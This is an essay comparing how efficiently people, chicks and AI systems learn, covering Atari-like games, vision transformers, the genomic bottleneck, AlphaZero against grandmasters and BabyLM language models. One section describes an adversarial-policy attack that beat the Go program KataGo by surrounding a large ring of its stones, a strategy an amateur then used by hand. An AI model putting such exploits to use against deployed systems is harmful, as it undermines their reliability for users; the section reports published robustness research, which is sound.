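EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people on roughly two-thirds. Double DQN, a version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. EMPA also explored similarly to people. Both touched a deadly kind of object only a handful of times before avoiding it, while Double DQN touched it hundreds or thousands of times.

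The comparison with Double DQN is lopsided. People usually finished a game within 1,000 actions, a stage at which Double DQN is still taking random actions to gather data. Tsividis and colleagues say they don't intend Double DQN as a serious account of how people learn.

Even EMPA's match with people depended on a lot of help. EMPA received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't need to see. It described the games using part of the language they were programmed in, so its designers had already narrowed the problem to the right kind of answer. The games also paused for as long as EMPA planned its next move, but kept running while people thought. But people knew some things that EMPA didn't, such as that a game usually has only one way to win.

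EMPA's speed came from both good assumptions and methods that could use them. When the researchers replaced its purposeful exploration with mostly random exploration, it failed at many games, and removing parts of its planner also hurt its performance.

With suitable assumptions, a program can learn some new games about as fast as people do. That makes it more plausible that people's speed in such games comes largely from what they already know. But programmers wrote EMPA's assumptions, and EMPA isn't a neural network. The researchers don't settle whether a network could learn equivalent assumptions from data. If it could, but only after trillions of words or millions of hours of video, a fair comparison would have to count that earlier training as well as the faster learning on each new game. The method may also fail in settings that don't fit EMPA's list of descriptions, which would include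 most of ordinary life.

### Raising chicks and networks on the same sights

All of these experiments use adults, whose past experience nobody can control. Newborn animals have much less of it. A chick can walk on its first day, so researchers can hatch it in the dark and decide everything it sees afterwards. It also imprints, meaning it grows attached to the first conspicuous object it sees and stays close to it.

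Justin Wood raised chicks alone in chambers with screens on two of the walls. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a shape on a screen, rocking back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed that shape from a new angle and the other showed an unfamiliar shape. Most chicks spent more time near the familiar shape, even when the unfamiliar one looked more like what they had seen in the first week.

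Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, gave neural networks nearly the same visual experience as the chicks. They rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual chick around inside it and recorded 80,000 images of what it would have seen. They used these images to train vision transformers, a kind of network with very little built-in knowledge of how images are organised. The networks learned without labels, by giving similar internal codes to images seen within 300 milliseconds of each other, on the assumption that what is in view rarely changes in that time. The transformers recognised the shape from new angles about as well as the chicks or better, although the smallest one scored lower than the larger ones.

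The chicks and the network had the same surroundings, but not the same number of images. The researchers estimate that a chick's visual system updates ten times a second, which gives about 430,000 images on the first day if the chick sleeps half the time, and about 3 million over a week. The network had 80,000 images, equal to a little over two hours of viewing, but trained on each one 100 times, or 8 million in total. It had either nearly 40 times fewer images than a chick sees in a week or more than twice as many, depending on whether repeats count.

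The tests also differed, because a chick shows what it knows by walking towards a screen. To test a network, the researchers froze it and trained a simple classifier on its internal codes, using labelled pictures of both shapes. In the main test, those pictures covered 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, far more than any chick had seen before its test. The networks still matched the chicks when the classifier was trained on only one range, and a version without labels scored above chance. But every classifier that used labels had been trained on pictures of the unfamiliar shape, while no chick had seen that shape before its test.

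Some of a network's score comes from its design. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, tested convolutional networks before and after training, on a task where guessing gets 50%. A 34-layer network scored 76.1% with its weights still random, and training with their best method added only 4.2 points. A 10-layer network, which has less built-in structure, started lower at 60.1% but reached 88.9% after training. Anyone who saw only the trained scores would attribute the larger network's result to learning, when most of it came from the architecture and the classifier.

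When the machines had to act for themselves, they mostly failed. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), from the same laboratory, let 312 artificial agents move through the virtual chamber for a million steps each. The agents had no classifier to help them afterwards and, like the chicks, had to choose a screen and go to it. All the chicks imprinted, but only 37% of the agents did. Among the chicks, 87% recognised their shape from new angles, compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar shape, because on the screen it looked more like what they had seen before.

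These agents had small networks, so their vision may have been too weak. But they also got a reward for finding something new, whereas a chick wants to stay near its object. Since networks can learn to recognise the shape from the same sights, I suspect that the missing drive explains much of the failure. If so, part of the chick's advantage is an inherited drive that more visual experience would not supply.

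Even a chick hatched in the dark has had a little visual experience, because waves of spontaneous activity pass across an animal's retinas before its eyes receive any light. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) describes networks that trained only on simulations of such waves and developed the large-scale organisation of a newborn's visual system. Some of what looks inborn may therefore have been learned before birth. The same doubt applies to the core knowledge of objects and number that psychologists find in infants. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) leans towards the view that this knowledge is innate, but also calls its origin in individuals unclear.

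### What a genome can hold

A newborn's genome limits how much information it can inherit. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, or two bits, so the total is about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compares this with the size of the brain's wiring diagram. With 10<sup>11</sup> nerve cells, it takes about 37 bits to say which cell a connection leads to. For 10<sup>14</sup> connections that comes to

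$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Spread evenly, the genome would have one bit for every 17,000 connections. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck, and concludes that the genome must contain rules for wiring up a brain instead of a list of connections. Such rules can be very short. "Connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.

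Zador thinks that animals owe most of their behaviour to inheritance rather than clever learning. Spiders can hunt as soon as they are born, and a colt can walk within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig the kind of burrow their biological parents would have dug. Natural selection drew on the experience of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Zador therefore describes an outer loop of evolution and an inner loop of individual learning. In this view, training a network from random weights has to accomplish what both loops do, so comparing all of its training with one animal's lifetime is unfair to the network.

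How much we should add to the human side for evolution depends on what we count. If we count all the experience that natural selection drew on, people are far less sample-efficient than any AI system. If we count only what a baby receives through its genome, we add at most 750 megabytes. A leading language model's weights would take up nearly 7,000 times as much space, assuming one byte per weight and Dwarkesh's estimate of 5 trillion weights. The second count makes more sense for comparing how people and machines learn within a lifetime, because a learner can use only what it has received. The first is more relevant to what it would take to repeat evolution's search, which comes up in forecasts of takeoff.

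Some people conclude from the genome's small size that evolution gave us an architecture and reward signals, but hardly any learned parameters. On Dwarkesh's podcast, the researcher Adam Marblestone suggested that reward signals in the genome, such as hunger, pain, curiosity and a response to other people, might explain much of human sample efficiency by steering children towards useful experience. Byrnes puts more weight on a learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. Either would fit easily into the genome's 750 megabytes. The code that defines and trains a large language model is much smaller than that, though the model's trained weights are not.

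But learned knowledge can pass through a bottleneck if it compresses well. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, using a network of about 600,000 weights that reads handwritten digits. They trained a second network, 322 times smaller, to generate those weights, much as a genome guides the growth of a brain. Before any training of its own, the larger network then read 94% of new digits correctly, compared with 98% after full training and 10% by guessing. With 1,038-fold compression, it still read 79% correctly. So a genome might hold some learned skills in compact form, as the spiders and deer mice suggest. But both compression factors are far below the factor of 600,000 for a whole human brain.

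In a harder task with colour photographs, the networks with an inherited start began at a higher score and then improved along the same curve as networks that had started from nothing. The inheritance gave them a head start equivalent to a fixed amount of training, but it didn't make them learn faster. The benefit also depended on the next task. Compressed knowledge of digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. Knowledge from the photographs helped with house numbers when the researchers passed on only the network's first layers, which respond to simple features, but did harm when they passed on only the last layers.

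Correcting for a head start is fairly simple, because we can start counting both learners from the same score. It is harder to correct for an inherited ability to learn more from each lesson. If evolution gave people a better learning algorithm, that counts as prior knowledge in the broad sense used here, but correcting for it would remove what we want to measure. Chollet's formula avoids this problem by counting only information about the solution to the task as prior knowledge. In real designs, though, knowledge can't always be separated from the method of learning. For example, a convolutional network treats every part of an image alike, which partly reflects a fact about the world and is partly a way of learning.

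### Making the correction

In practice, someone comparing two learners can begin by listing what each brings to the task and what could be done about the difference. For Frostbite, the list might look like this:

| Knowledge | The person | DQN | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | A working visual system | The same detectors across the whole screen, but little else | Train the network on other images or games first |
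| What fish, birds and igloos are | Known | None | Replace them with plain shapes |
| How objects move, fall and support one another | Known since infancy | None | Build it into the program |
| How video games usually work | Known from other games | Receives the score as its reward | Recruit people who have never played one |
| What the keys do | Mostly familiar | None | Scramble the keys |

Giving the machine knowledge that people already have is usually a better correction than hiding that knowledge from people, since a person can't really forget. But if the machine gains the knowledge through extra training, the amount of that training belongs in the report along with the result. Where hiding knowledge is the only option, it helps to run the machine on the altered task too. If the machine also learns more slowly, the change may have made the task harder as well as hiding what people knew.

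Some differences will remain, and a fair comparison should name them and give the result from more than one starting point, to show how much the answer depends on that choice. If we count from the first game of Frostbite, DQN had played more than 2,700 times as long as Lake's colleagues needed to match the tester's score, and its score was still lower. If we count from birth, a 20-year-old has had about 110,000 waking hours, or roughly 120 times as much experience as DQN. Counting from the first game ignores what the person already knew, while counting from birth treats every waking hour as practice for Frostbite.

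Which figure matters more depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company deciding whether to use an AI system for a new job needs to know how fast the system learns with all its prior knowledge. A researcher asking whether a learning algorithm is as good as the brain's needs learners with similar backgrounds. So far, that means simple cases, such as a chick and a network that have each seen only one rocking shape.

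## A worked comparison: self-play programs and human players of chess and Go

Chess is a good test of the whole procedure because people and programs play by the same rules and can be rated on the same scale of skill. The Elo system rates players by their results, and a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Masters start at 2,200, and grandmasters are usually rated above 2,500.

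The machine in this comparison is AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from self-play, with a separate training run for each game. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero trained on chess for about nine hours. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

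### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the game's result. Its weights start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

To choose a move, the program runs a tree search, which tries out possible continuations on an internal board. In training, it makes 800 tries per move. The search favours moves that the network gives a high probability, that have led to promising positions so far, or that have had few tries. Whenever the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the average evaluation of the moves that led there. The search usually spends most of its tries on good moves, so the share of tries each move received is a better guide than the network's original probabilities. If the network gave a knight move 10% but the search spent 400 of its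 800 tries on it, the network is then trained to give that move 50%.

The program plays both sides to the end of the game. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and $v$ is the predicted one, so the first term penalises bad predictions. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ towards the search's shares $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better targets.

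*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, reports a total of 44 million chess games. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to play them, which works out at 3.7 seconds of one chip's time per game. At the published 40 milliseconds a move, a game would last about 92 moves, counting both sides. That is a plausible length for a chess game, so the published figures are consistent with each other.

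### When did AlphaZero pass a grandmaster?

AlphaZero passed grandmaster level well before the end of its nine hours of training, so the full 44 million games overstate how many it needed to reach that level. On the published rating curve, it overtook Stockfish after four hours, or 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. If it played at an even pace, it had played about 19 million games by then. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the figure at about 20 million.

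Stockfish was already far stronger than any person, so four hours and 19 million games are upper limits for reaching grandmaster level. These limits are more reliable than an estimate based on the exact point where the curve crosses 2,500, because the curve's ratings come from games between programs at one second a move. A 2,500 rating from those games may not be equivalent to a grandmaster's 2,500.

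### A grandmaster's hours and games

Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, asked 104 Argentinian players how many hours a week they had practised in each year of their careers. The 34 players whose progress to master level they could trace needed 11,053 hours on average, with a range from 3,016 to 23,608. Some players had practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters.

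These figures are for masters, and none of the three grandmasters in the study reported their hours. The international masters, who rank just below grandmasters, averaged about 28,000 hours over their careers to date. We can use that as a rough figure for a grandmaster. It may be too low, since grandmasters are stronger, or too high, since it includes practice after the players reached their level. The players also reported all these hours from memory.

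The study didn't count games, so we assume ten a day for 20 years, which comes to 73,000. AlphaZero played about 600 times as many in total, and about 260 times as many by the time it passed Stockfish.

The true number for a person could be quite different. The players Gobet and Campitelli studied spent an average of 6,727 hours practising with others, including in tournaments, before they became masters. If they spent all of that time on one-hour games, they played about 6,700 games. The three grandmasters reported playing an average of 122 speed games a week. At that rate, they would play about 127,000 games in 20 years. AlphaZero's 19 million games are about 2,800 times the first figure and 150 times the second.

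AlphaZero's number is the less certain of the two, because it could have reached grandmaster level well before it passed Stockfish. But it played nearly 1,400 games a second, so it had played 73,000 games after 54 seconds and about 1,200 training steps. To match the person's sample efficiency, it would have had to go from random play to grandmaster level in that time. Even if it took only half an hour, it needed more than 30 times as many games as the person.

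Games are a better unit than hours for comparing practice at chess, because AlphaZero can finish a whole game in the time a person takes to consider one move. Counting hours would misleadingly suggest that AlphaZero needed less practice than the grandmaster, since its 5,000 chips played for a total of 20,000 hours before it passed Stockfish and the grandmaster practiced for 28,000. Hours are more suitable for a real-time game such as StarCraft, where an hour contains about the same amount of play for everyone.

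AlphaZero learned more reliably than people do. Silver and colleagues report similar performance in all their independent runs. Among the players Gobet and Campitelli studied, about a quarter of those who took up serious chess by age 12 became international masters or grandmasters, compared with about 2% of those who started later. These low success rates would reduce people's score under Chollet's formula, which weights each course of training by its chance of success, but our comparison includes only people who succeeded.

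### Counting the computation

The research group Epoch AI lists AlphaZero's training compute as 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. That figure seems to include only the updates to the network, not the games it learned from, which took far more computation.

We can estimate the missing part from the size of the network. Its main layers have about 24 million weights, and it applies each of them at all 64 squares with one multiplication and one addition. That makes about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per position. The total for self-play is then

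$$44\ \text{million games} \times 92\ \text{moves} \times 800\ \text{positions} \times 3 \times 10^{9} \approx 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is about 90 times Epoch's figure. The count assumes that every try in the search needs a new evaluation, so it may be somewhat high.

Epoch's figures for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, differ in the same way. One table gives 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, while another analysis gives more than 10<sup>23</sup>. The same calculation for AlphaGo Zero's longest run gives about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, so the higher figure probably includes self-play. Anyone using a database's compute figure for a self-play program should check whether it includes self-play.

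By the time it passed Stockfish, AlphaZero had used about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. A grandmaster's 28,000 hours of practice are about 10<sup>8</sup> seconds. If a brain is equivalent to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, that practice took 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or about 24 times as much as AlphaZero used. But if the brain is equivalent to only 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second, the grandmaster used a quarter as much as AlphaZero. With Epoch's lower figure, which leaves out self-play, AlphaZero would have used less than the grandmaster across the whole plausible range for the brain, so leaving out self-play can change which of them appears to have used less compute.

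AlphaZero's compute was low because each game took little compute, not because it learned a lot from each game. One game took it about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP, while a brain at the central estimate does 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> in an hour-long game, about 16,000 times as much. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* raises the case of a simulated human brain that has to play as many games of Go as AlphaGo Zero did. In chess, a brain that needed 19 million hour-long games would use nearly 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 700 times as much as the grandmaster.

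### Rules, teachers and opening theory

AlphaZero learned without any human games, but it did start with some knowledge. Silver and colleagues list what they built in:

- The network's layout matches the grid of the board.
- The program has perfect knowledge of the rules, which it uses to work out the positions in its search and to recognise the end of a game.
- The inputs and outputs encode special rules such as castling and draws by repetition.
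- The typical number of legal moves determines how much randomness the program adds to its choices when exploring.
- Very long games count as draws.

AlphaZero used a learning method that DeepMind had developed for Go, including settings that an automatic search had tuned for AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind therefore didn't have to repeat that tuning for chess.

Perfect knowledge of the rules is probably the most helpful item on the list, because it lets the program look ahead without ever misplacing a piece. A person can learn the rules in an afternoon but still makes mistakes when imagining positions several moves ahead. DeepMind's later program MuZero works out the rules from experience (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*), learning its own model of the game and searching inside that model. It reached a standard similar to AlphaZero's, so exact rules inside the search were useful but not essential.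 MuZero did still receive the list of legal moves in the actual position and the result of each game, as a human beginner would.

More built-in knowledge can greatly reduce the number of games a program needs. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* describes FUSc#, an older chess program with a conventional search. It improved considerably after 119 games, though its developers estimated that it would need more than 50,000. Its rating peaked at about 2,000, below master level. Measured against a low threshold, FUSc# might look more sample-efficient than AlphaZero, but it never reached the threshold we are using here.

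A grandmaster starts with much more than the rules, including years of general experience with plans, opponents and spatial patterns. The grandmaster also learns from other people's chess. All the international masters and grandmasters in Gobet and Campitelli's study had been coached, compared with 67% of players without an international rating. Coached players had ratings 168 points higher after the researchers allowed for time spent practising with others. That doesn't show that coaching caused the difference, and Burgoyne (2019) found no support for the idea that formal instruction makes serious study more effective. *The role of practice in chess* (Campitelli and Gobet, 2007) found that books and game databases were important for reaching a high level.

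Books and databases matter to our comparison because they let a grandmaster learn from games other people played. The 12 most popular human openings each appear more than 100,000 times in one online database, and AlphaZero discovered them all for itself. Crediting the grandmaster with a million games' worth of other people's experience would favor AlphaZero, since nobody studies that many games, but AlphaZero's 19 million would still be 19 times as many.

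### The results together

The table uses AlphaZero's figures from when it passed Stockfish. The last column shows how the results change when we vary the most uncertain inputs.

| What we count | Grandmaster | AlphaZero | Who comes out ahead | With other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 to 16 years | At most 4 hours | AlphaZero, by at least 11,000 times | Still AlphaZero on a single chip, at about 2.3 years |
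| Games | 73,000 | At most 19 million | The grandmaster, by up to 260 times | Up to 150 to 2,800 times, depending on the person's games; about 30 if AlphaZero needed only half an hour |
| Compute | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | At most 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | AlphaZero, by about 24 times | From the grandmaster by 4 times to AlphaZero by 2,400 times |
| Prior knowledge | General experience, coaches, books and opening theory | Exact rules, the board's layout and a method tuned on Go | AlphaZero started with less | Little change without exact rules in the search, as MuZero showed |

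The range for the grandmaster's time comes from players' biographies. Magnus Carlsen hardly played until he was eight and became a grandmaster at 13. In an older group of strong players, those who learned the game early took about 16 years to achieve their first grandmaster result.

A single first-generation TPU, roughly as fast as a top graphics card of 2017, would have needed 20,000 hours (about 2.3 years) of nonstop play to produce AlphaZero's 19 million games, plus some time for updating the network. AlphaZero's lead in elapsed time therefore comes partly from each copy playing much faster than a person, as well as from running many copies in parallel.

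If we also count the laboratory's development time, the lead shrinks much further. DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, beat a professional player in 2015, and AlphaZero appeared at the end of 2017, so DeepMind needed more than two years to develop the method. The human counterpart would be the centuries players spent developing opening theory.

### Learning and looking ahead

AlphaZero's rating measures the trained network and the search together. Only the network's weights come from learning, while the search is computation the program repeats for every move. Plaat reports that removing the search from AlphaGo Zero lowers its rating by about 2,000 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the version with search should score about 100,000 game points against the network alone for each one it loses.

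Human players also look ahead, but they consider far fewer moves. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) estimate that a grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands and a conventional chess program tens of millions. The figures for the two programs are consistent with about one second of search. With a minute per move, AlphaZero would examine several million positions.

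The threshold therefore depends on how much search we allow. If AlphaZero could examine only a few hundred positions per move, it would play worse and might need more training to reach grandmaster level. But search alone can't explain its strength, because Stockfish examined about a thousand times as many positions per second and still lost. AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

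The grandmaster may use more compute per move than AlphaZero. AlphaZero uses about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP in one second of search, while a brain, at the central estimate, uses 1.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> in three minutes. Limiting both players to examining the same number of positions would favour the person, but an equal compute limit would probably favour AlphaZero.

A better report would give the program's rating both with and without search. Speed chess is a rough human equivalent of playing without search, since players get only five minutes for a whole game and must rely more on recognising patterns. Gobet and Campitelli found that speed and standard ratings correlated at 0.83, so the same people tend to do well at both. That fits the idea that pattern recognition accounts for much of a strong player's skill, though even speed chess involves some looking ahead.

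### AlphaGo Zero

The results for Go follow the same pattern. AlphaGo Zero learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. After 36 hours, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. It was then halfway through a three-day run of 4.9 million games, so it had played about 2.4 million. If a Go professional also plays 73,000 games, AlphaGo Zero needed at most about 34 times as many.

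A second, larger version trained for 40 days and played 29 million games. Using that total would raise the ratio to about 400, even though most of those games came after the program had passed every human. The 2.4 million figure may make the program look like a faster learner than it was, because DeepMind rotated and reflected each Go position to get eight equivalent training examples, which it did not do for AlphaZero.

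The first 36 hours of training took roughly 1.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, calculated the same way as for chess. If a Go professional practises as much as our chess grandmaster, the program used about a seventh of the person's compute on the central estimate for the brain, and 14 times the person's compute on the low estimate.

People describing AlphaGo Zero often confuse the hardware used for training with the hardware used for playing. MIRI (2017), an AI safety institute, says the program "uses 4 TPUs", but that is what it needed to play a match. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that the three-day training run used 6,380 TPUs for self-play, and that renting them would have cost about $3 million.

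Later programs also learned Go with much less computation. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, which surpassed an earlier program, ELF OpenGo, after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. ELF had trained on thousands of them for two weeks. Wu estimates that KataGo needed a fiftieth of the computation and attributes much of the reduction to improvements that aren't specific to Go. Learning Go by self-play therefore doesn't always take as much computation as AlphaGo Zero used.

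### How an amateur could beat a superhuman program

KataGo became far stronger than any professional by ordinary measures, but it had a weakness that a good amateur could exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to defeat KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat the new program.

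The winning strategy was to let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. People could learn this strategy too. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The strategy also worked against other leading Go programs. KataGo remained vulnerable even after extra training to resist this kind of attack.

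The amateurs beat the special program, which beats KataGo, which beats the amateurs. Elo ratings can't represent these results because they put all players on one scale. The amateurs would have to be rated above the special program, and the special program above KataGo, so the ratings would wrongly predict that the amateurs usually beat KataGo, even more easily than they beat the special program.

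A program and a person with the same win rate against ordinary opponents may have learned different things. Self-play teaches a program to handle positions that arise against versions of itself, and those games are unlikely to expose a blind spot that the versions share. Human players face many different opponents and can change their approach after a strange loss.

A rating is therefore only one possible threshold for measuring learning speed. Another is that a player doesn't keep losing to the same simple plan. KataGo didn't meet that threshold after millions of games, while ordinary strong players probably do. The elapsed time and game counts for AlphaGo Zero are still correct for the threshold we chose, but they don't measure how long a program needs to learn everything a professional knows about Go.

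### Does AlphaZero learn faster than human champions?

*Learning to Play*, Plaat's textbook on reinforcement learning in games, says that AlphaZero "learns much faster than human champions" because it needs only days to exceed a level that people take years to reach. The book adds in the next paragraph that AlphaZero's sample efficiency is still low, so it agrees with our table on the facts and differs only in what it means by "faster".

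Plaat credits much of the programs' speed to self-play, which provides a natural curriculum because the opponent is always about as good as the learner. This may help explain why AlphaGo Zero trained faster than the original AlphaGo, which started with human games. It is a weaker explanation for the programs' lead over people because, as Plaat also points out, human teaching usually goes from easy to hard, and chess clubs match players with opponents of similar strength. AlphaZero learned in less elapsed time than people because it used 5,000 chips that each played a game in about four seconds.

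An accurate version of the claim would be: "In four hours, with 5,000 chips playing in parallel, AlphaZero went from random play to beating the best conventional chess program, but this took about 19 million games, hundreds of times as many as a grandmaster is likely to play in 20 years."

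## A worked comparison: language models and children learning language

By the age of 12, a child has heard roughly 24 to 84 million words. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024 for anyone to download, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and Llama 4 Scout, from 2025, trained on about 40 trillion. Two Chinese open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3, trained on 14.8 trillion and 36 trillion. If four tokens make about three words, each model trained on at least 130,000 words for every word the child had heard.

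The child's figure comes from *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, and multiplies it by 12. The underlying recordings stop at age four, so the later years are extrapolated.

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) uses a wider range. Frank, a psychologist who studies how children learn language, estimates that a child hears up to a million words a month in a talkative home and about a tenth of that in a quiet one. Books can add 10 million words a year, so a well-read 20-year-old may have reached 400 million. The table shows how many words each model trained on for every word the person has heard or read.

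| Person | Words so far | Chinchilla (1.4 trillion tokens) | Llama 3.1 (15 trillion) | Llama 4 Scout (40 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old in a quiet home | 6 million | 175,000 | 1.9 million | 5 million |
| 12-year-old, low estimate | 24 million | 44,000 | 470,000 | 1.3 million |
| 12-year-old, high estimate | 84 million | 12,500 | 130,000 | 360,000 |
| Well-read 20-year-old | 400 million | 2,600 | 28,000 | 75,000 |

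Frank put the gap at up to five orders of magnitude for children and at least three for the most literate adults, which roughly matches the Chinchilla column. The gap has grown since then because companies now train on more text. This doesn't mean their models have become worse learners, since the ratio reflects how much text a company chose to use, which may be far more than the model needed for any particular skill.

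### Why children might need fewer words

Frank suggests three explanations for the gap, which could all be partly right. Evolution may have given children knowledge of objects and people, or a brain structure that acquires it quickly. Children also see, touch and taste the things that words refer to, while a language model learns what a lemon is mostly from text. And much of what children hear comes from conversations they take part in, with adults who simplify their speech. Frank doesn't list brain size as an explanation, and the scaling formula discussed earlier suggests that greater size alone would reduce the data a language model needs by less than a factor of ten.

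Frank also warns that part of the gap may come from testing. Researchers usually give children simple tasks with a lot of help, and give language models complicated reasoning problems.

### Choosing a skill they share

The words a child hears mostly teach one or two languages and everyday life. The model's trillions of tokens also cover dozens of languages, programming, medicine and law. We can't just subtract the text on those subjects, since some of it also helps with English. It is easier to pick a skill that both learners acquire and ask how much text a model needs to learn it.

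Testing grammar is a better way to compare language models with children than testing next-token prediction, which even small models do better than people. The usual test is BLiMP, a large collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

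Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train the best language model they can on about as many words as a child hears. One track allows 100 million words, the 84 million rounded up. Another allows 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. In the first round, participants used text from the organisers, a little over half of it transcribed or scripted speech. The rest included children's books and Wikipedia.

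| Model in the 2023 round | Training text | BLiMP | Language-understanding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 84% |
| BootBERT | 100 million words | 86% | 79% |
| ELC-BERT, the overall winner | 100 million words | 85% | 78% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 100 million words | 75% | 70% |
| ELC-BERT, small version | 10 million words | 80% | 74% |

On grammar, the best entry came within about three percentage points of people. It also slightly beat Llama 2, which was trained on roughly 15,000 times as much text. So most of Llama 2's text wasn't necessary for its grammar score, and a ratio based on all of that text greatly exaggerates how much text a model needs to learn grammar.

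Llama 2 still did better on the language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BabyLM entries also received extra training on each of these tasks, while Llama 2 only had examples in its input. The organisers had first tested their baseline models without extra training, and the models scored no better than chance.

The winning models used LTG-BERT, a variant of BERT that combines several recent improvements and suits small amounts of text. BERT models learn by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. Other teams improved their results by training on shorter passages or by having a small model imitate a larger one. Many teams tried giving the model easy text first and harder text later, as parents and schools do, but this mostly didn't help.

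### The rounds from 2024 to 2026

GPT-BERT won both text tracks in 2024, according to *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025). It learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. Going over the text more times also improved scores in that round, so for 2025 the organisers capped the total words a model could read, counting repeats, at ten times the word limit. This usually means ten passes over the text.

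*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with that limit in place, the organisers' best version of GPT-BERT averaged 63.0 on the language tasks in the 100-million-word track, while the winning entry averaged 58.4. In the smaller track, a method that concentrates training on words the model predicts poorly beat the baseline by 58.3 to 57.3. Some models matched a 70-billion-weight Llama on BLiMP, but all of them fell short of people on the language-understanding tasks.

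The 2026 round added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) lists the best grammar scores on the leaderboard in early May as 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese, each on its own test. The limit on repeats probably explains part of the drop from 86% in 2023, though the organisers also changed the training text and rewrote the evaluation software.

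Small changes to the learner still produce gains. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes models that learn how to split words into pieces instead of using a fixed list of pieces. With 100 million words of training text, this raised a GPT-style model's BLiMP score from 74.7% to 78.2%. For comparison, increasing the text from 10 million to 100 million words raised the ordinary version's score from 65.2% to 74.7%.

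In the 10-million-word track, the top entry on 8 September 2026 came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that ran its own research programme. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that the system searched the literature, designed training methods and tested them. The leading entries' overall scores were very close, and their BLiMP scores ranged from 67% to 73%.

### What the word limit leaves out

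A BabyLM model and a child can have the same word count but different experiences, and the largest difference is repetition. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words reads a billion words, which is 12 to 42 times what a 12-year-old has heard. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, point out that a child hears each sentence only once. The BabyLM organisers argue that people can learn again from their memories, but Bazin and colleagues say the organisers haven't justified this. The same dispute arises over replayed Atari games, and here too, reporting both the size of the text and the total number of words read avoids having to settle it.

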